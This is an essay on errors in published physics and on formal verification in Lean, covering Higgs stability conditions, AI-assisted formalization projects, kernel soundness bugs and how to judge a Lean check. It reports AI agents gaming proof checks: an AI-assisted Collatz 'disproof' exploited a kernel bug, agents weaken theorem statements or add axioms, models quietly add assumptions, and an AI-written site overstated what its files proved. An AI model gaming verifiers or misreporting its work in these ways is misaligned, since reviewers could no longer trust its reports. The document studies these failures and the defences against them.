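V4 = λ1(|Φ1|² + |Φ2|² + |Φ3|²)² + λ3 Σ|Φi|²|Φj|² + λ4 Σ|Φi†Φj|²,

where both sums run over the three pairs of doublets. If one fixes the total size of the fields, V4 depends on just two variables and is linear in both. The values that these variables can take fill a trapezoid. A linear function on a trapezoid is lowest at a corner, so V4 is never negative if and only if it passes a test at each of the four corners.

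The right-hand column below gives V4 at each corner for one choice of couplings, λ1 = 2, λ3 = −7 and λ4 = 2, with every non-zero doublet of length 1.

| Doublets at the corner | Condition | V4 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | λ1 ≥ 0 | 2 |
| Three, all parallel | 3λ1 + λ3 + λ4 ≥ 0 | 3 |
| Two, perpendicular | 4λ1 + λ3 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Three, along lines 60° apart | 3λ1 + λ3 + λ4/4 ≥ 0 | −1.5 |

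The real vacuum leaves electromagnetism intact, which requires parallel doublets, and most earlier authors had checked only those. Four of the five papers contained both conditions for parallel doublets (a single doublet counts as parallel). One of the four also contained the condition for two perpendicular doublets, but none contained the condition for three doublets 60° apart. Ivanov had warned about checking only parallel doublets a year earlier, in a paper with Francisco Faro on a related model.

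Ivanov and Vazão explain that if the symmetry is exact, the quadratic part has the same value in every direction, so a vacuum with parallel doublets can be a minimum only if V4 is at its lowest there. If V4 is positive at that point, it is positive everywhere. Two of the five earlier papers therefore gave the right verdict for any model with an acceptable vacuum, although they did not show why.

The same conditions fail once physicists break the symmetry softly, which means adding quadratic terms that do not respect it. They often do this because the exact model cannot produce realistic quark masses. Suppose one takes the couplings in the table and adds

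4(−|Φ1|² + |Φ2|² + |Φ3|²).

The potential then has a local minimum of V = −2 at |Φ1| = 1 and Φ2 = Φ3 = 0. Adding a small amount of the other two doublets raises the energy, so the model appears stable, and it satisfies the conditions in both of those papers. But if all three doublets have length s and lie along lines 60° apart, V = 4s² − 1.5s⁴, which is already −8 at s = 2 and falls without limit as s increases.

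Whether the fault is a gap or a false result depends on which models a physicist applies the conditions to. Ivanov and Vazão found the fault by rederiving the conditions more geometrically, and the trapezoid makes it obvious that four corners need checking.

Their own paper has a misprint. After deriving a further condition that matters only if a certain coupling is positive, they write that the condition is unnecessary if that coupling is positive. The second "positive" should be "negative". The formula is right, and anyone who works through it will see what they meant.

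### A correction that was itself wrong

Not every reported error is real. In *Note on "Vacuum stability of a general scalar potential of a few fields"*, Song (January 2024) reported a mistake in another part of Kannike's 2016 paper, the part about a Higgs doublet H and two real fields φ1 and φ2. Kannike replied the same month, in *Rebuttal of 'Note on "Vacuum stability of a general scalar potential of a few fields"'*, that the mistake was in Song's correction.

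If h stands for |H|², and one sets the coefficient of h² to 1, the potential has the form h² + bh + c, where b and c depend on φ1 and φ2. For fixed non-zero values of these two fields, it is positive for every h ≥ 0 if and only if c is positive and either b ≥ 0 or b² < 4c. Song stated this correctly. He then looked for conditions under which b ≥ 0 for all φ1 and φ2, or else b² < 4c for all φ1 and φ2. But b can be positive for some values of the fields and negative for others, as Kannike pointed out. For example, take

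V = h² + (3φ1² − φ2²)h + φ1⁴ + φ2⁴.

When φ2 = 0, b is positive but b² is 9φ1⁴, which is more than 4c. When φ1 = 0, b is negative. So neither of Song's alternatives holds for all φ1 and φ2. Yet the potential is stable, because whenever b is negative, its absolute value is at most φ2², so b² is at most φ2⁴, which is less than 4c.

This is another mistake with quantifiers. Every whole number is even or odd, but that does not mean they are all even or all odd. Lean would have rejected the argument at that step, as it did the 2006 argument. This error has the opposite effect, though, because Song's conditions are too strict and exclude stable potentials.

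Ivanov and Vazão regard errors in that direction as safe, since any model that passes can be used for further work. However, such errors may lead physicists to overlook good models. Belyaev, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Dimuon Signature from Two-Component Scalar Dark Matter at the LHC*, openly accept this risk. They use a set of conditions for three doublets that, as a later paper had noted, are sufficient but not necessary, and they leave the excluded models unexplored. This does not affect their predictions for the model they simulated.

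### What brute force can catch

Physicists in this field also test their conditions numerically. In May 2026, Jurčiukonis and Lavoura, in *Conditions for boundedness from below of a Δ(54)-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model*, reduced the stability of another three-doublet model to eight inequalities. They generated a million random quartic potentials and searched numerically for the minimum of each. The search found 561,771 that were never negative, and exactly the same potentials satisfied the eight inequalities.

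The test found no disagreement in a million draws, so the rate of disagreement for potentials drawn this way is below about 4 in a million (95% exact interval). A test like this would very likely expose a mistake such as Kannike's missing phase or Song's confused alternatives, because both affect whole regions of parameter space. It would not expose the error in the 2006 theorem, because a random draw almost never lands exactly on a boundary and this test left out the quadratic part, without which the theorem is true.

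The paper by Jurčiukonis and Lavoura also contains a small error. They write the full potential as V = μN + λ̂N², where N is the total squared length of the doublets and λ̂ depends on their direction. They assume that μ is negative and state that V has a lower bound if and only if λ̂ is at least zero at eight particular points. But if λ̂ is exactly zero at one of them, V = μN in that direction, which decreases without bound as N grows. The inequalities therefore need to be strict for the full potential, although they are correct as printed for the quartic part alone, which is what the computer tested.

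Ivanov and Vazão had made the same observation about their model in a footnote, explaining that with an exact symmetry the quartic part must be strictly positive. The slip is hardly serious, since replacing "at least zero" with "positive" repairs it and the difference would not show up in any numerical study. But the statement is false as written, and formalizing it would have forced someone to fix it.

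These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted how many papers on Higgs stability are right. But they make Tooby-Smith's extrapolation more believable than his single paper does, at least for papers that claim exact conditions. False statements are probably common in such papers if a wrong equality sign counts. False statements that would lead a physicist to study an impossible model look rarer, and the clearest examples are Kannike's and those in the A4 model. Extending this conclusion to the rest of physics would be guesswork.

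### What formalization has found in mathematics

Mathematicians have formalized far more of their subject in Lean than physicists have, partly because they fear small errors. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes researchers who see a proof fail because of a tiny mistake, rebuild it, and then find more mistakes. When formalizers find a fault in published mathematics, it is often a gap in the proof.

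Mathematicians translating old proofs into a computer language accidentally found an error in a 60-year-old proof that underlies a widely used branch of mathematics. They soon repaired it, according to *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*, a news report on Kowatek's blog. Their fix is more like the repairs Meiburg and colleagues made to the new proof of the quantum Stein's lemma than like the Higgs case, where the theorem itself had to change.

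Formalization can also confirm a result when people had reason to doubt that it had been fully checked. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) reported that mathematicians using Lean had verified a difficult recent theorem by Peter Scholze. Cases like this belong in the denominator of any error rate, but they tend to make the news only if the theorem is famous.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a much larger test because it draws on decades of research papers. After Anthropic released a formal proof of the theorem, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared selected parts of that proof with the papers behind it. For each part, one AI agent listed where the paper and the Lean code agreed and where they differed. A second agent checked the list against both, challenged apparent mismatches, and looked for anything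 the first had missed. None of the differences Asher investigated established an error in the literature or in Lean.

This is good news, but it confirms less of the literature than one might expect. The proof only has to handle Frey curves, which are the curves that would arise from a solution to Fermat's equation, and Asher found that some intermediate results in Lean cover only those curves. If a paper's general version of such a result were false for some other curve, the Lean proof would still be valid.

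Definitions can also differ. One central step shows that a curve is "modular". The standard account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor defines this through geometric maps. The Lean version instead requires certain numbers obtained from the curve, one for each suitable prime, to match the coefficients of a special function called a modular form. Deriving the geometric maps from the matching numbers takes a further theorem, which Asher's audit did not find in the Lean code.

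Asher's published examples include corrections from the second agent's pass. An audit that stopped after the first pass would have misreported some of the comparisons, much as Song's note reported a mistake that Kannike had not made. Any survey that uses AI to count errors in physics papers would need to check the errors it flags in the same way before anyone could trust the total.

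## March to December 2026: physics formalized since the discovery

The larger physics projects that followed the Higgs formalization relied on AI far more than Tooby-Smith had. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, an October 2026 review of the field by Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, distinguishes three ways of working. Some people still write nearly all the Lean code themselves. Others design the formalization and let a model suggest definitions and fill in proofs. In the third approach, an "AI-blitz", a model produces as much as it can and a person looks at the result afterwards.

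In March, four researchers at Harvard and MIT released a formalization of a simple quantum field theory. They wrote the key definitions by hand and then worked mainly through coding assistants. In April, *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) presented 200 university-level physics problems with Lean proofs that language models had written under one physicist's supervision. In September, Yin, Taylor, Englund and Koppens applied autonomous formalization to a whole textbook, Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, and turned its exercises into a benchmark for AI systems (*AxQM*, 2026).

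Other projects were narrower. Ilin used a partly autonomous AI system to formalize an equilibrium of the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations, which describe a plasma. Josephson's group, which had earlier formalized theories of gas adsorption, verified a program that calculates surface areas. Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith proved theorems about models with SU(5) symmetry, a proposed way to unify three of the fundamental forces. Physicists usually scan many such models by computer to find ones that work, but ruling out all the others requires a proof.

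### Physlib after the merger

The merger added quantum information to the subjects that PhysLean already covered. Coverage is uneven, and the electromagnetism is still basic. Reservoir (2026), the package index for Lean, listed a build of 174 megabytes on 17 June, up from 171 megabytes thirteen days earlier, although build size is a poor guide to how much physics a library contains. Reservoir's *Physlib* page lists only two packages that depend on the library. In one of them, AI systems write and review the code while people supply the plans and the review criteria.

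Contributions to the core library must pass automated style checks and human review, and the Physlib community (2024) asks for them in small steps. Reviewers want readable code, documentation of the physics and results that others can reuse. They often close low-quality proposals generated by AI. Many physics projects also accept a new definition only with lemmas that constrain its meaning, such as known special cases, symmetries and limits.

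Krippendorf and colleagues advise contributors to state physical assumptions as hypotheses of a theorem, where every reader can see them. An assumption declared with Lean's `axiom` command would be available to all later results, so any contradiction it introduced would affect them too.

PhyslibAlpha, a separate part of the project, has a lighter review process so that it can accept AI-assisted work faster. Reviewing is likely to remain the bottleneck, because Physlib has seven maintainers and, unlike Mathlib, no organization that hires people to review contributions.

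Formalization does not seem to have overturned another physics paper since March. Krippendorf and colleagues give two examples of errors it has found in physics, the Higgs theorem and the small imprecisions in the new proof of the quantum Stein's lemma. The lack of further cases is only weak evidence that false theorems are rare, because none of the three large projects of 2026 checked the main claim of a much-cited research paper, as Tooby-Smith had done. They formalized textbook material and a theorem from the 1970s.

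### A free quantum field in Lean

The theorem from the 1970s concerns the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions. Physicists often define such a theory by a path integral, which adds up contributions from every possible history of a field φ. If one treats time as an imaginary number, spacetime becomes ordinary four-dimensional Euclidean space and each history has the positive weight e^(−S). For a free field of mass m,

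S = ½ ∫ ((∂φ)² + m²φ²) d⁴x.

"Free" means the particles do not interact. The weight only looks like a probability, because it multiplies a uniform measure over all possible fields, and no such measure exists in infinitely many dimensions.

*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition in a textbook by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, in which a quantum field theory is a probability measure μ on distributions. A distribution φ is a generalized function that may be too rough to have a value at any point, but it has an average φ(f) against each smooth test function f. The function Z(f), the mean of e^(iφ(f)) over all φ, determines the measure, which has to satisfy five axioms. These are called the OS axioms after Osterwalder and Schrader, who showed how to get from a Euclidean theory back to a quantum theory in real time.

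| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| OS0, analyticity | Z(z₁f₁ + … + zₙfₙ) is a smooth complex function of the complex numbers z₁ to zₙ, without singularities |
| OS1, regularity | The size of Z(f) is at most exp(c(‖f‖₁ + ‖f‖ₚᵖ)) for a fixed c > 0 and a fixed p from 1 to 2, with an extra condition if p = 2 |
| OS2, Euclidean invariance | Shifting, rotating or reflecting f leaves Z(f) unchanged |
| OS3, reflection positivity | If A depends only on the field at positive times, the mean of A times the complex conjugate of its mirror image in time is never negative |
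| OS4, ergodicity | The average of a quantity over a very long time equals its mean over μ |

OS3 ensures that the quantum theory has no negative probabilities, and OS4 that it has only one vacuum.

For the free field,

Z(f) = exp(−½ ∫∫ f(x) Δ(x − y) f(y) d⁴x d⁴y),

where Δ is the covariance, which measures how strongly the field at x and the field at y are correlated. The four researchers proved in Lean that a measure with this Z exists and satisfies all five axioms.

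The probability measure's existence follows from Minlos's theorem. If Z is continuous, equals 1 at f = 0 and meets a positivity condition, and the space of test functions is "nuclear", then exactly one probability measure has this Z. Nuclearity is a technical property that stops probability from escaping to infinity.

The first release assumed Minlos's theorem, the nuclear property and a theorem from complex analysis. Douglas and an outside contributor, Matteo Cipollina, later produced separate versions that assume nothing beyond Lean and Mathlib. The Lean version of OS4 covers a smaller class of quantities than Glimm and Jaffe's, and the argument that it implies theirs is in the paper but still not formalized in Lean.

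### Working backwards with coding assistants

The project began in July 2025 with an informal outline, which Douglas and Hoback gave to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to translate into Lean. The results were poor, though they suggested which definitions the project would need. The researchers then wrote the basic definitions and the five axioms themselves.

From then on they mostly worked backwards. They asked a coding assistant to prove an axiom and, if it got stuck, to propose a simpler lemma that would complete the proof. They then assumed the lemma until someone could prove it. Since a proposed lemma might be false, they had other models review it and sometimes tested it on numerical examples. The tools improved quickly over the nine months. In February 2026, Claude Code proved Bochner's theorem, the finite-dimensional counterpart of Minlos's theorem, in two days and almost on its own.

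Definitions caused more insidious trouble. Several turned out to be wrong, including early versions of the axioms. The most instructive case was the covariance, which physicists routinely write, up to a constant factor, as

Δ(x) = ∫ e^(ip·x)/(p² + m²) d⁴p.

The researchers used this formula without question until Ron Nissim, a mathematician, joined the project and noticed that the integral does not converge absolutely. The positive and negative parts of the integrand each integrate to infinity, so any finite answer depends on how one cancels them.

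Mathlib assigns the value zero to an integral that does not converge absolutely. If this made Δ zero, Z(f) would be 1 for every f, and μ would describe a field that is certain to be zero everywhere. That field satisfies all five axioms, OS0 to OS4, so Lean could have accepted a complete proof of them for a theory with nothing in it. The researchers replaced the integral with an explicit formula involving a Bessel function, which has no such ambiguity, and began checking systematically that their integrals converge absolutely.

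### Woit's objection

In *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit (2026) argued that the project had chosen the wrong thing to formalize. Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, had taken a graduate course on this subject from Jaffe in 1979. He said the proof is standard and nobody suspected a subtle problem in it. He thought most of the work went into forcing the free field into a "measure-theoretical straight-jacket". Osterwalder and Schrader's original axioms do not mention measures, and for a free field only the positivity axiom takes real effort to check.

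He also objected that the definition would not lead to progress. It suits real scalar fields, but the Standard Model also needs gauge fields and fermions. Even for scalar fields, he wrote, mathematicians have proved that this approach gives only free theories in four or more dimensions. He argued that progress would require a new definition of a quantum field theory, and he feared that AI and formalization would keep physicists, especially graduate students, working on old, unproductive approaches.

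None of the four researchers signed a comment under the post, but their paper explains why they chose Glimm and Jaffe's definition. It turns the problem into one about probability measures, which Mathlib covers well. Other definitions need operators in Hilbert space, on which Mathlib has much less. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and list free fermions and interacting theories in two dimensions among the next steps. They say a probability measure can also describe the Yang–Mills theory of gauge fields without matter.

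Other readers disputed parts of Woit's case. Arnold Neumaier replied that the results in four dimensions rule out only theories built from a lattice in a particular way. A commenter signing as A.J. thought a verified proof of Minlos's theorem was valuable in itself, because mathematicians use the theorem widely and the early literature is getting harder to read. But Erhard Seiler, who wrote a 1982 monograph on the subject, agreed with Woit that the definition is restrictive. He wrote that physics gives no reason to demand a probability measure and that the demand excludes some theories, though fermions alone are often not an obstacle.

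Woit is right that the theorem was never in doubt. That made it a good test of the tools, because any failure would have come from the formalization rather than the mathematics. But it also means the project has little bearing on whether Lean can help with quantum field theories that nobody knows how to define.

### FormalScience and its 200 problems

Meadows and colleagues wanted a method that a physicist with little experience of Lean could use. Their pipeline, FormalScience, has four stages:

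1. GPT-5.1 turns a bare chain of equations into a question with a worked answer, using five examples written by people as a guide. A physicist checks that the question and answer fit together.
2. GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 writes the Lean code, and any error messages go back to the model until the code compiles.
3. The model assesses how well the code matches the worked answer. The physicist accepts the result or asks for improvements, for at most three rounds.
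4. A script splits the code into separate problems and compiles each of them again.

FormalPhysics is a collection of 200 problems, mainly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. One physicist produced it in a month for about $50. Meadows and colleagues published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

They also tested how well models translate the problem statements without a physicist's help. In the table, the first number is the percentage of translations that compiled. The second is the percentage that another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated as preserving the logic of the original.

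| Model | Single attempt | Second attempt with error messages | Agent with repeated corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1 / 24 | 1 / 23 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 13 / 27.5 | 4.5 / 23 | not tested |
| Kimina-7B | 51.5 / 10.5 | 23 / 9.5 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5 / 73 | 7.5 / 77 | 31 / 72.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.5 / 76.5 | 17 / 82 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Sonnet-14B | not tested | not tested | 52 / 10.5 |
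| Qwen3-Coder-30B | not tested | not tested | 5.5 / 59 |

FormalScience itself scored 100 for compilation and 72 for preserving the original logic. The compilation score is less impressive than it looks, because the pipeline keeps correcting each problem until it compiles. According to the judge, more than a quarter of the formal statements had lost part of the original logic, even though a physicist had supervised them.

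Meadows and colleagues describe a trade-off between writing code that compiles and preserving its meaning. Kimina-7B fits this, but across the models the correlation between the two is about zero, which suggests that they are different skills. The results also depend on which model judges them. A smaller judge rated only 28% of GPT-5.1's first attempts as preserving the logic, compared with 76.5% in the table. The models tested are also older, and according to Krippendorf and colleagues, AI formalization has changed dramatically since mid-2025. They say general-purpose models are now very good at proving results, though weaker at choosing definitions.

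### Notational collapse and abstraction elevation

Code that compiles can still differ from the original physics in several ways. Meadows and colleagues call these differences drift. One kind, notational collapse, replaces the objects of a physical theory with simpler ones and occurs in more than three-quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs.

One example concerns a quantum oscillator, such as a vibrating atom. In suitable units, its position q and momentum p are operators for which the order of multiplication matters, with qp − pq = i. The problem defines a = (q + ip)/√2 and a† = (q − ip)/√2 and multiplies them:

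a†a = ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq)) = ½(q² + p² − 1).

The oscillator's energy is ½(q² + p²), or a†a + ½. The lowest value of a†a is zero, so the oscillator's lowest energy is ½. In the Lean version, however, q and p are complex numbers, so the algebra Lean checked is correct but doesn't describe a quantum oscillator. The order of multiplication makes no difference for complex numbers, so the terms qp and pq cancel and the energy of ½ disappears.

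Abstraction elevation replaces a calculation with an abstract statement that assumes the hard part. It occurs in about a quarter of the collection. One problem is to derive Gauss's law for gravity, which relates the gravitational field on a closed surface to the mass inside. The usual derivation integrates an equation for the field over the enclosed volume, then uses the divergence theorem to turn the volume integral into a surface integral.

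The Lean version has three real numbers, S, V₁ and V₂. It assumes V₁ = 4πG V₂ in place of the field equation and S = V₁ in place of the divergence theorem, and concludes that S = 4πG V₂. It contains no integrals and no surface. Another problem is to find the potential energy of an electric charge, and its proof amounts to x − 0 = x.

This kind of drift could have hidden the error in the Higgs paper. If a model had tried to prove that condition C guarantees stability and failed at the marginal case, it could have added the hypothesis that J4 is positive in every direction. Lean would then have accepted the proof, and a careless reader might have taken the 2006 theorem as confirmed. Krippendorf and colleagues warn that models sometimes add assumptions like this to simplify a derivation.

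### What resists formalization

Some of these failures occurred because FormalScience relied on Mathlib, which does not directly support vector calculus or Dirac notation, the usual notation for quantum states. More work on libraries such as Physlib can fill those gaps.

Path integrals are harder to formalize because they often lack a rigorous definition. In quantum gravity, physicists sum over all possible shapes of spacetime, but no one has rigorously defined a measure on those shapes. Nor has anyone rigorously constructed the Yang–Mills theory behind the strong force in four dimensions. A formalizer can still assume that such a measure or theory exists and prove what follows, but the theorem applies to nothing if no object has the assumed properties.

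Divergent series raise a different problem. Physicists usually expand a prediction in powers of a small coupling g and calculate the first few terms. In the discussion of Woit's post, the mathematical physicist John Baez explained that most experts think these series diverge. The first few terms can match experiments very well, but adding more terms would eventually make the agreement worse.

A path integral over a single number x shows the difficulty. Let

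I(g) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−x²/2 − gx⁴) dx.

Expanding in powers of g and integrating each term gives

I(g) "=" 1 − 3g + 52.5g² − 1732.5g³ + …

For g = 0.01 the terms shrink at first, to about 0.0004 at the seventh power of g, and then grow without limit. A physicist would stop early and get a good answer. In Lean, someone has to decide what the equals sign means:

| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| The infinite sum equals I(g) | False for every g > 0, because the sum diverges |
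| The two sides have the same coefficients as formal power series | True, but gives no numerical value for I(g) |
| I(g) differs from 1 − 3g by at most 52.5g² | True if g ≥ 0 |

The bottom row is the useful one. Its proof uses the fact that e^(−t) differs from 1 − t by at most t²/2 for t ≥ 0. Setting t = gx⁴ and averaging over x gives the bound, which places I(g) within 0.00525 of 0.97 at g = 0.01.

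The condition g ≥ 0 is easy to leave out on paper because the series looks the same for negative g. But when g is negative, x²/2 + gx⁴ has no lower bound and the integral is infinite. The missing hypothesis is that the potential is stable, which is what the 2006 paper was meant to test.

In this example, anyone can prove the error bound. For most approximations in physics, no one has such a bound, so a formalizer has to assume one or prove a weaker statement. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend writing the size of the error and the range of validity into the theorem as hypotheses, which physicists don't usually do. In some cases there is no useful series at all. Baez gave the example of the strong force at low energies, where physicists calculate particle masses with supercomputers and rules of thumb.

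Physics papers also leave many assumptions unstated, such as that a denominator is never zero. About a quarter of the FormalPhysics proofs state premises that the original problem left implicit, which Meadows and colleagues consider the one clearly beneficial form of drift. Before proving anything, someone has to work out what a paper claims, and this is often the hardest part because a physics paper may mix definitions, calculations and interpretation without stating a theorem.

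Douglas and colleagues found long algebraic calculations unexpectedly hard to carry out in Lean, given that most are already rigorous. They would rather leave them to computer algebra systems that can send Lean a certificate to check. They see more value in formalizing the conventions around a calculation. For instance, a wrong sign convention caused a long disagreement between theory and experiment over the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and they think formalization might have caught the error.

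## July to December 2026: what a Lean check establishes

A physicist who hears that Lean has checked a paper may draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that Lean made no logical mistake, that the theorem it accepted is the one in the paper, and that the paper's own proof is correct. In the second half of 2026, people found counterexamples to each conclusion, and AI was involved in most of them.

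### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. At each step, an even number is halved, and an odd number is tripled and increased by 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof, and reported the bug. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same method would also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture.

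The cause was a missing check on inductive types, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its terms. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Definitions can be nested, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees".

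Some types have phantom parameters, inputs that are not used to build their terms. If each list came with a label unrelated to its contents, for example, the label would disappear from the auxiliary type, and the kernel would never check it. Someone could put an expression there that broke Lean's typing rules and use it to derive `False`.

Ordinary Lean code can't do this, because the part of Lean that reads it checks the label first. The disproof got around that check with a metaprogram, a program that builds definitions and sends them straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but De Moura disagreed. An attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

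The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which pick out one component of a structure. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was a week old when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

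The Lean developers pushed a fix for the official kernel one hour after Gopinathan's report. They released the patched version the same day (Lean, 2026) and warned in its release notes that the bug could be exploited even with Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

A second kernel had made the attack harder, since it now needed two different bugs. Extra kernels help only to the extent that people wrote them independently. A third one, lean4lean, would not have made the attack any harder, because Mario Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types, including the bug, from the official kernel. He is developing lean4lean together with a proof that it is correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types.

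### How reliable is Lean now?

Less than a week before Gopinathan's report, Lean (2026) released a fix for another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes de Moura as predicting that "this is going to keep happening."

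A check can also go wrong outside the kernel. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), with a screenshot of Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function that extracts parts of text strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

When Thomas Hales discussed Lean's reliability in October, he started with its logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that careless definitions of sets, such as the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves, lead to contradictions. Hales describes two remedies from the following decade. One was a set theory whose axioms rule out such sets, and the other was type theory, in which writing one down is a syntax error.

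Lean uses a type theory. For mathematicians used to sets, Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Werner, which shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. So a contradiction in Lean's logic would probably mean a contradiction in something close to ordinary set theory, which mathematicians have used for about a century without finding one.

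That is good evidence for the logic, but the Collatz bug was a programming mistake. By October the Lean developers had a kernel that addressed such mistakes too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that users could recheck a project with four additional kernels by running `lake check --paranoid`.

| Kernel | Language | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | It is the reference for the others |
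| nanoda | Rust | Bailey wrote it independently |
| lean4lean | Lean | It follows the official kernel closely, and a proof of its correctness is under way |
| con-leche | Lean | It comes with a proof that it is consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | It is a translation of con-leche, with a proof that the translation is faithful |

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz kind. The official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is partly circular, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. Con-ron guards against these bugs because Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same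 ones.

Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. De Moura says the present method for external kernels will not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. But for anything the size of a physics paper, running five kernels takes little computing time. If current versions of all five accept a proof, a kernel bug is very unlikely to explain a surprising result.

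### Buzzard's four questions

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote a guide for people who read that a theorem must be right because Lean checked it. His post, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it:

| Question | One way to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and the definitions it uses |
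| Does the code compile? | Run it, preferably in a sandbox |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Look for `sorry`, extra axioms and altered statements |
| Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Run other kernels |

Buzzard's example for the first question is a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because it is only a statement, but nobody could compile a proof of it.

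A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous, because it does have a proof. In December, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed an example in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equation with the condition that the sum of the two primes minus the even number equals zero. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

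For some theorems, even reading the statement is a lot of work. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the theorem's statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

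He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against many possible mistakes. If someone had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, for example, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that leaves out some simple groups.

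Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

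*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes how an AI agent can cheat by weakening the theorem, leaving a `sorry` in the proof, or adding an axiom. The paper's system prevents the agent from editing the theorem statement, then uses Comparator to reject any proof that contains `sorry` or an axiom not on an approved list.

*The Footprint Moved* describes how Artificial Wasteland, a site written by an AI model, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Every kernel accepted all 26. But two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on an axiom that the site had said they did not use. Thirteen descriptions on the site's pages overstated what the files proved. The sample is small and the site examined itself, but the result fits the other evidence that the kernel is rarely the weak point.

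### OpenAI's 722 papers

Buzzard wrote his post in response to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October. OpenAI has since retracted three of them, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error.

Buzzard writes that "around 45%" of the 722 papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but he later gives the number as 290, or 40%. He does not explain the difference. The count of 290 is probably the better figure because he uses it for the more detailed comparison that follows.

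In around 38 of the 290 cases, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 papers, roughly a third of the total, whose code at least states it. One of the 38 is a paper claiming to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which is not the paper's main result, though Buzzard calls it an impressive achievement. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation.

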